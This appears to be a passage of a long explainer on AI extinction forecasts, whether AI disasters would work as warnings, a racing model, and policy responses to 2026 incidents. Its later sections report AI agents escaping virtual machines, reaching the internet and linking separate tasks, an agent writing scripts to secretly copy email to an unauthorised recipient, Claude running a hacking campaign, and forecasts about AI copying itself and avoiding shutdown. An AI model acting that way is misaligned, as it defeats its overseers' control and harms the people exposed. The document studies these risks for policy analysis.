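The forecast fell from 65 to 30 per cent in less than a year, which is a good reason not to rely on its value at any one time. The forecasters may have learned something, or different people may have joined. The question is due to resolve in June 2101, so few of them will find out whether they were right.

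Forecasters on Metaculus have also given a 30 per cent chance that the population will fall by at least a tenth within five years at some point before 2100, and a 37 per cent chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure. Multiplying these gives about an 11 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe. The chance that AI causes a 95 per cent fall is then about 3 per cent if the conditional forecast is 30 per cent, and about 7 per cent if it is 65 per cent. The lower figure is close to the chance of extinction that the AI experts gave in 2022, but a 95 per cent fall would leave some 400 million people alive, far more than the number at which Rodriguez expects extinction to become likely.

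### Why concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed so much about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended some of them.

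The participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among sceptics and fell from 25 to 20 per cent in the concerned group. Each group could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the gap.

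Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100. Sceptics gave 1 per cent and the concerned group 32 per cent. Dividing the final existential forecasts by these gives a chance of going all the way of 12 per cent for sceptics and about 63 per cent for the concerned. (The division is approximate, since a permanent collapse could begin without so many sudden deaths.)

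The final existential forecasts differ by a factor of about 170. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about how likely AI is to kill most of humanity, where the forecasts differ by a factor of 32. The rest is a difference of about a factor of 5 in how likely such a disaster is to become existential.

The sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill people in remote places, and expected society to respond well. Participants on both sides also argued about what an AI would want. One concerned participant, reasoning much as Soares does, wrote that an AI willing to kill 60 per cent of people would very likely not care about sparing the rest. A sceptic answered this kind of reasoning by noting that people kill cockroaches at home, but nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Neither argument is about how much more capability an AI would need to get from catastrophe to extinction.

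The groups also differed on the most likely cause of extinction. The concerned group's medians for extinction by 2100 were 12 per cent for an AI causing it intentionally, 3 per cent for an AI causing it unintentionally and 0.5 per cent for misuse. The sceptics' medians were 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03 per cent respectively, so they rated misuse as the most likely cause. The two groups' medians for misuse causing a catastrophe short of extinction were within a factor of ten of each other.

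### How far a disaster would move the sceptics

The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They made quick forecasts of about ten minutes on 33 questions and spent about an hour on each of four others. One question, which they answered both ways, concerned "escalating warning shots". It required two AI-caused disasters:

- The first kills at least 10,000 people or does at least $1 billion of damage within three days.
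- The second, within three years of the first, kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $10 billion of damage within three days.

Misuse would count if the disaster would have been smaller without AI advances after 2022. A disaster caused by a terrorist using an AI-designed weapon could therefore count, as could one caused by an AI acting alone.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: existential risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: existential risk if it happens |
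|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disaster with over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 3% | 0.25% | 17% | 32% |
| Escalating warning shots, ten-minute forecast | 0.20% | 0.32% | 9% | 37% |
| Escalating warning shots, one-hour forecast | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown in the wild | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |

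The median sceptic puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 per cent. Two escalating disasters would raise that estimate to 0.32 per cent after ten minutes' thought, or to 1.3 per cent after an hour's. The thirteenfold increase is large, but it would still leave the median sceptic almost 99 per cent sure that AI would not cause such a catastrophe.

That might mean sceptics think killing 100,000 people takes far less capability than ending humanity, or that they expect governments to respond effectively after the first disaster. It could also be because the question counts damage without deaths. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage by a common estimate, so two costly cyberattacks could meet the definition without killing anyone. The forecasts don't show which of these explanations is right.

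In the ten-minute version, escalating disasters raised the concerned group's median to 37 per cent, but in the one-hour version the median was 17 per cent, lower than their initial 25. One concerned participant put the risk after such disasters at 90 per cent and another put it at 6. Some may have focused on how dangerous AI would have to be to cause the disasters, and others on how much safer people would become in response. Each group had only 11 people, so a few changed answers could move the median a lot.

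These questions cover disasters that kill thousands of people, which the tournament left out. Nearly every pair of escalating disasters would include one large enough to count as the single disaster in the table's first row. Dividing the ten-minute forecast for a pair by the one for a single disaster therefore gives a rough chance that a single disaster, if it happened, would belong to an escalating pair. That chance is about 7 per cent for sceptics and 53 per cent for the concerned. Both disasters had to happen by 2030, so the sceptics' figure may be low partly because they thought there was too little time for a second.

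The sceptics' median forecast would rise to 1 per cent if METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. This rise is nearly as large as the one 100,000 deaths would cause. Some concerned participants thought the same finding might make the world safer, because it would show that testing worked and could prompt governments to act.

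Rosenberg and colleagues warn that little is known about how accurate such conditional forecasts are, and many participants called their own answers speculative. Some participants changed their minds in ways their forecasts had not predicted. Concerned participants mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three lowered theirs during the project because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

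The last event in the table is the closest to a question about capability, though it concerns forecasters' beliefs about technology in general. If top superforecasters became at least 90 per cent sure that a technology able to cause extinction would exist by 2100, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI this century would rise to only 0.75 per cent, while the concerned group's would stay at 25 per cent. The sceptics evidently doubted that such a technology would exist, but this can't be their only reason for optimism, since their forecast would stay below 1 per cent even if they were nearly certain it was coming.

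## Whether a warning would be recognised and acted on

A wide capability range gives people time to act on a lesser disaster, but they can waste that time. If AI takes 24 months to cross the range and governments need 12 to respond, governments have a year to spare. But if they spend the first 12 months on the wrong restrictions, they have to start again with only 12 months left and more capable AI. If nobody finds out that AI was involved in the disaster, governments may not restrict it at all.

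### Eight conditions for an effective warning

In 2026 a group of researchers who want to halt the most advanced AI development listed eight conditions that a warning would have to meet to lead to effective action. The table applies these conditions to a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help and to a cyberattack on a service such as electricity or fuel, largely following the researchers' reasoning.

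| Condition | What it requires | AI-assisted pandemic | Attack on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Uncertain | Met |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent something worse | Uncertain | Probably met |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people | Met | Met if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | Its effects come quickly, so people don't get used to them | Met | Uncertain |
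| Unexpected | People had not thought it would happen | Met | Doubtful |
| Attributed to AI | People believe AI played an important part, whether or not it did | Doubtful | Probably met |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development instead of wanting more of it | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Available response | Somebody has a workable policy ready and is in a position to promote it | Uncertain | Uncertain |

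If a disaster had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the eight conditions for an effective warning, given that it met the ones before, it would have only a 17 per cent chance of meeting them all. Five such disasters would have about a 60 per cent chance of including at least one effective warning, if their chances were independent. But they probably wouldn't be, because each disaster makes the next one less surprising.

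The list is also stricter than it needs to be. Some disasters that were not sudden have led to new laws, and a response short of halting AI could still reduce the danger.

### An AI-assisted pandemic

A pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. It is less clear that it would be timely, because it could exhaust governments while hardly slowing AI development. Many AI researchers can work from home, and data centres need few staff.

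Attribution is harder, because investigators would first have to establish that somebody had made the pathogen, and then that AI had given important help. A pathogen designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. Scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19 and have not settled where the 1918 influenza began.

The best evidence might be in an AI company's records of its users' conversations. But a company may keep old conversations only if its safeguards flagged them as dangerous, and safeguards that failed to stop the attacker may also have failed to flag him. The company might also prefer to hide what it found. A careful attacker could split his questions across several accounts and models, or run a freely available model on his own computer and leave no records with any company. Police might still find that computer, or a terrorist group might boast about its methods,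 so attribution is doubtful but possible.

Even if people learned that AI had helped to cause the pandemic, they might want more AI. Scientists would probably be using it to develop vaccines and treatments, and governments would want to use it to watch for the next outbreak. Proposals to slow AI development would then seem likely to delay this work.

### An attack on critical infrastructure

Attacks on infrastructure already happen without advanced AI. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline down. The Ukraine attack was more sophisticated, but few people outside the security profession remember it. The Colonial attack never reached the pipeline's controls, yet it led to panic buying, queues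 at petrol stations and a response from the White House. An attack apparently has to interrupt something people use every day to make an impression.

Investigators would also have a better chance of detecting AI's role in a cyberattack than in a pandemic. When attackers used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which they changed their code revealed that they were using it. AI companies can sometimes identify an attack themselves, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it found that Claude had carried out most of a hacking campaign.

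People expect cyberattacks, however, and have seen many in the news and in films. If attacks get a little worse each year, the public may not decide at any single moment that something has changed. To be recognised as a warning, an attack would have to be unusually destructive, or the AI's part in it unusually large.

A backlash against AI is also uncertain, because defenders need AI too. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities attackers had misused also made Claude crucial for defence. If a hostile state carried out the attack during an international crisis, people would be angry with that state and might want their own government to have better AI. They would probably turn against AI itself only if attacks continued and AI defences visibly failed to stop them.

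### Blaming the terrorist or the stupidity of the AI

Yudkowsky and Soares think a disaster caused by a weaker AI could speed up the development of stronger ones. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine what AI companies might say after a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon. The companies might argue that the real danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say that the AI had been too stupid to notice and that the solution was a smarter one.

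Both explanations could be true. If a terrorist started the pandemic, misuse was the cause, and restricting access to dangerous models would be a sensible response. A more intelligent AI might well be harder to trick. But it would be a mistake to conclude that an AI nobody misuses is safe, since the disaster would provide no evidence about that.

An accident or a hostile AI could be just as confusing. Suppose an AI in charge of intensive-care machines decides that patients would suffer less if they were dead, and kills several thousand of them in different ways. One hospital might report a power failure and another a faulty software update, while a family suspects murder. By the time investigators connect the deaths, many people will have settled on an explanation or lost interest.

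A misdirected response to a disaster can also happen to help. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could likewise use a disaster caused by a much weaker AI to justify a ban. This would require such politicians to be in office in several countries when the disaster happened.

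### How far Covid-19 is a fair comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is Covid-19. Before the pandemic, experts had warned that a dangerous pathogen might escape from a laboratory, and they were particularly worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or better at spreading. Covid-19 killed millions, and experts could not rule out that it had come from a laboratory. A ban on gain-of-function research would have affected few scientists and sacrificed only small benefits. Yet in August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares still described the research as continuing largely unhindered around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

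This is good evidence that millions of deaths don't guarantee action against a possible cause. Governments did act decisively against the disease itself, which they knew was killing people, with lockdowns, enormous spending and vaccines that were ready within a year. They did much less about what might have started it. Covid-19 is therefore a close comparison for an AI-assisted pandemic, whose cause people would also dispute, but a poor one for a disaster that AI had clearly caused.

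At least one country learned more from a smaller outbreak. MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, and the government then created a procedure for approving new tests quickly in an emergency. It used the procedure within weeks of the country's first Covid-19 case, which let it test large numbers of people early. The MERS outbreak had a known cause and exposed a specific failure that officials could correct.

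### Disasters that did bring strict control

In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed all 128 people on board. Congress created a federal aviation agency two years later. Investigators now examine each crash in great detail. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the agency's knowledge with keeping fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours.

The drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, most of them in Europe, before its maker withdrew it in 1961. The harm came to light over several years. In the United States, where regulators had never approved thalidomide for sale, Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill ready, but it lacked support. The scandal gave it that support, and Congress passed a strengthened version in 1962. The law required companies to prove that new drugs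 worked, although the problem with thalidomide was that it was unsafe.

Nuclear accidents have produced much less agreement. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted against nuclear power and their government closed its reactors, but the last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while China resumed approving new ones the following year.

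If AI can cause an existential catastrophe, it would not be enough for one country to respond as Germany did and another as China did, because a single developer that carried on could endanger everyone. Caution also carried less risk in the earlier industries. A country that tested drugs more strictly might get some of them later, but it did not expect a rival to dominate it as a result.

### Why competitors might keep racing

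Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that even a clear warning might not slow a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all the mental work people can. Two competitors each decide whether to deploy an AGI first. Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of deployment, π the probability that the AGI is safe, and *D* the damage to each competitor if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the expected results are:

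- deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)*D*

The disaster term, *D*, is the same in both cases because an unsafe AGI harms everyone, no matter who built it. A competitor who expects the rival to deploy should therefore go first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose that winning is worth 40, deployment costs 10 and the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe.

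| Damage to each side if the AGI is unsafe | Deploy first | Wait while the rival deploys | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | −20 | 0 |
| 200 | −18 | −40 | 0 |
| 400 | −58 | −80 | 0 |

Deploying first is always worth 22 more than letting the rival deploy first. In what Tan calls the "suicide region", a competitor deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. When the damage is 200, this happens for any prize worth between 12.5 and 62.5. When the damage is 400, the upper limit rises to 112.5. So a warning shot that convinced both sides the damage would be twice as large would not change their decisions.

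A warning could make rivals hurry to deploy. Suppose each side believes that its own AGI would have an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 per cent. The advantage of going first then rises from 62 to 102 if the damage from a disaster doubles from 200 to 400. Greater fear of a disaster therefore makes each side more eager to prevent the other from deploying.

The 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had a similar effect. Americans already had reports of Soviet nuclear weapons and of a long-range missile test, but the satellite frightened them in a way that the reports had not. They responded by trying to overtake the Soviet Union. Within a year Congress had put large sums into education, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled.

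The table's last column, which Tan's comparison leaves out, shows that a competitor gains by deploying when its rival would have waited if the damage is 100, but loses if the damage is 200. At 200, it would therefore rather wait, as long as it can trust its rival to do the same. A warning that raised the expected damage from 100 to 200 would make an agreement much easier to keep. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reached a similar conclusion, but replies that it describes competitors who have not yet started to race, and that once a race is under way, each side assumes the other will go ahead.

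Inspections could make that assumption less likely to hold. Tan agrees that if each side could verify that its rival was far from deploying, both would have time to be careful, but expects a final race to deploy when one of them gets close.

A warning could also change people's estimate of π, which Tan doesn't consider when discussing warning shots. In the example, both competitors would wait if a disaster convinced them that an AGI had less than a 25 per cent chance of being safe, because the prize would no longer be worth the cost of deployment. A failed takeover attempt might convince them, but a terrorist's pandemic probably wouldn't, because it would reveal little about whether developers could control their own systems.

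Tan proposes changing what the competitors stand to gain or lose. The first to deploy would do better to wait if it also had to forfeit a deposit of more than 110 when its AGI proved unsafe, or if the loser of the race received more than about 34 per cent of the prize. Tan concedes that no company or state could post a deposit large enough to match the cost of global ruin, but a smaller one would still discourage some deployments. Somebody would also have to enforce these rules on both competitors, which is difficult if they are the United States and China.

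In October 2026 a panel in Washington discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents (Keith, *Panel*, 2026). That law guarantees victims some compensation, but it also limits what the industry has to pay. Copying the limit would weaken the deterrent that Tan's model requires.

### Learning from small incidents

People may not need a disaster if they can learn from smaller failures. AI systems are uneven in ability, and developers replace them often, so some will probably attempt things they aren't yet good enough to do. Governments usually find it easier to respond to a failure that has happened than to act on a prediction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology" that will take decades to transform the economy, favour this kind of approach. They want institutions to become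 more resilient and to gather better evidence as AI spreads.

Some developers also tie stronger measures to evidence. Before the incidents of 2026, Amodei had written that much more significant action might eventually be warranted, but only with stronger evidence of concrete and imminent danger. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. The company's long-term aim is a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence, like those used in other high-risk industries. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make these as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of AI.

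Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies understand their systems well enough to learn in this way. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, often without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

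OpenAI's response to its own incidents partly supports them. In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, a configuration error gave one of its research models limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents escaped from virtual machines, found new ways to reach the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI repaired the flaws the agents had found and moved its training environments offline.

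This was real learning and took only weeks, but it made the environments more secure without explaining why the models had tried to get out. In November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspected this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but was not certain. OpenAI can sometimes identify causes, as when it traced the July attack partly to faulty rewards in training.

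Outsiders can learn only from what companies disclose. Booth explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that the laws in California and New York did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because the harm it risked fell below their thresholds. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". If the public had heard about those incidents, the July attack would have been less surprising and there would have been more time to prevent it.

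Preparation can make an ambiguous warning more useful. Governments could decide in advance which events would trigger an investigation or a pause, before anyone knows which company an incident will embarrass. They could require AI companies to keep the records that investigators would need. Campaigners could have draft laws ready, as Kefauver did. Preparation also carries a risk, because people who are waiting for a warning may exaggerate whatever happens. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* (Klonick, 2026) argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face attack was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. If the public came to share that view, it might take the next incident less seriously.

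### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The Hugging Face attack is a partial test of these arguments. People knew within days of the disclosure that AI had carried it out, and they could still stop the agents. But the attack hurt nobody and interrupted no service that most people use, so it was much less visceral than a pandemic or a blackout.

Several of the measures people now associate with the attack came before it. California and New York had already passed laws on frontier AI. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, note that President Trump signed an order in June on government vetting of powerful models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill on frontier AI the same month, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

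The clearest effects were inside OpenAI. In August, after the escape, the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The September pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If AI capability doubles every four months, 11 days is less than a tenth of the doubling time, so the pause was valuable for the repairs OpenAI made rather than the time it gained. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but the groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

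These pauses count against the claim that companies will ignore anything short of a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence that the whole industry would slow down, because rivals would have to stop as well. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* warns that the industry's calls for a slower pace could become "performative restraint".

In Congress, the attack had a visible but limited effect. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models, as Baeza Garcia reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). In November, 26 members founded a caucus on AI safety, citing the attack and Anthropic's similar incidents. Seven are Republicans, which Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers notable given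 the White House's opposition to regulation. The caucus also plans to bring experts and officials together quickly after an incident to establish its causes, which could help with attribution next time.

A person can sometimes have more influence on legislation than an attack. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites sources who said that a bill under negotiation between Republican and Democratic senators owed most to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned publicly about the dangers of AI. The attack may have made senators readier to listen to him, so the two causes are hard to separate.

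The White House resisted binding rules. In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord under which the companies would have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It followed both the attack and months of argument about the speed of AI development, and it's unclear how much the attack contributed.

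The November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, are even harder to interpret. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. But people oppose data centres for reasons such as their electricity and water use, so someone who voted against one may never have heard of Hugging Face.

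The new majority has more ambitious plans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a reworked bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand safety incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement. It would override state laws only where they are weaker, so it could close the gap that let OpenAI choose whether to disclose the July attack. Other proposals range from independent testing of frontier models to Senator Bernie Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence.

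By early December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on what a law should contain. Trump can also veto any bill the Democrats pass. If AI capability doubles every four months, AI was by then more than twice as capable as when the attack became public.
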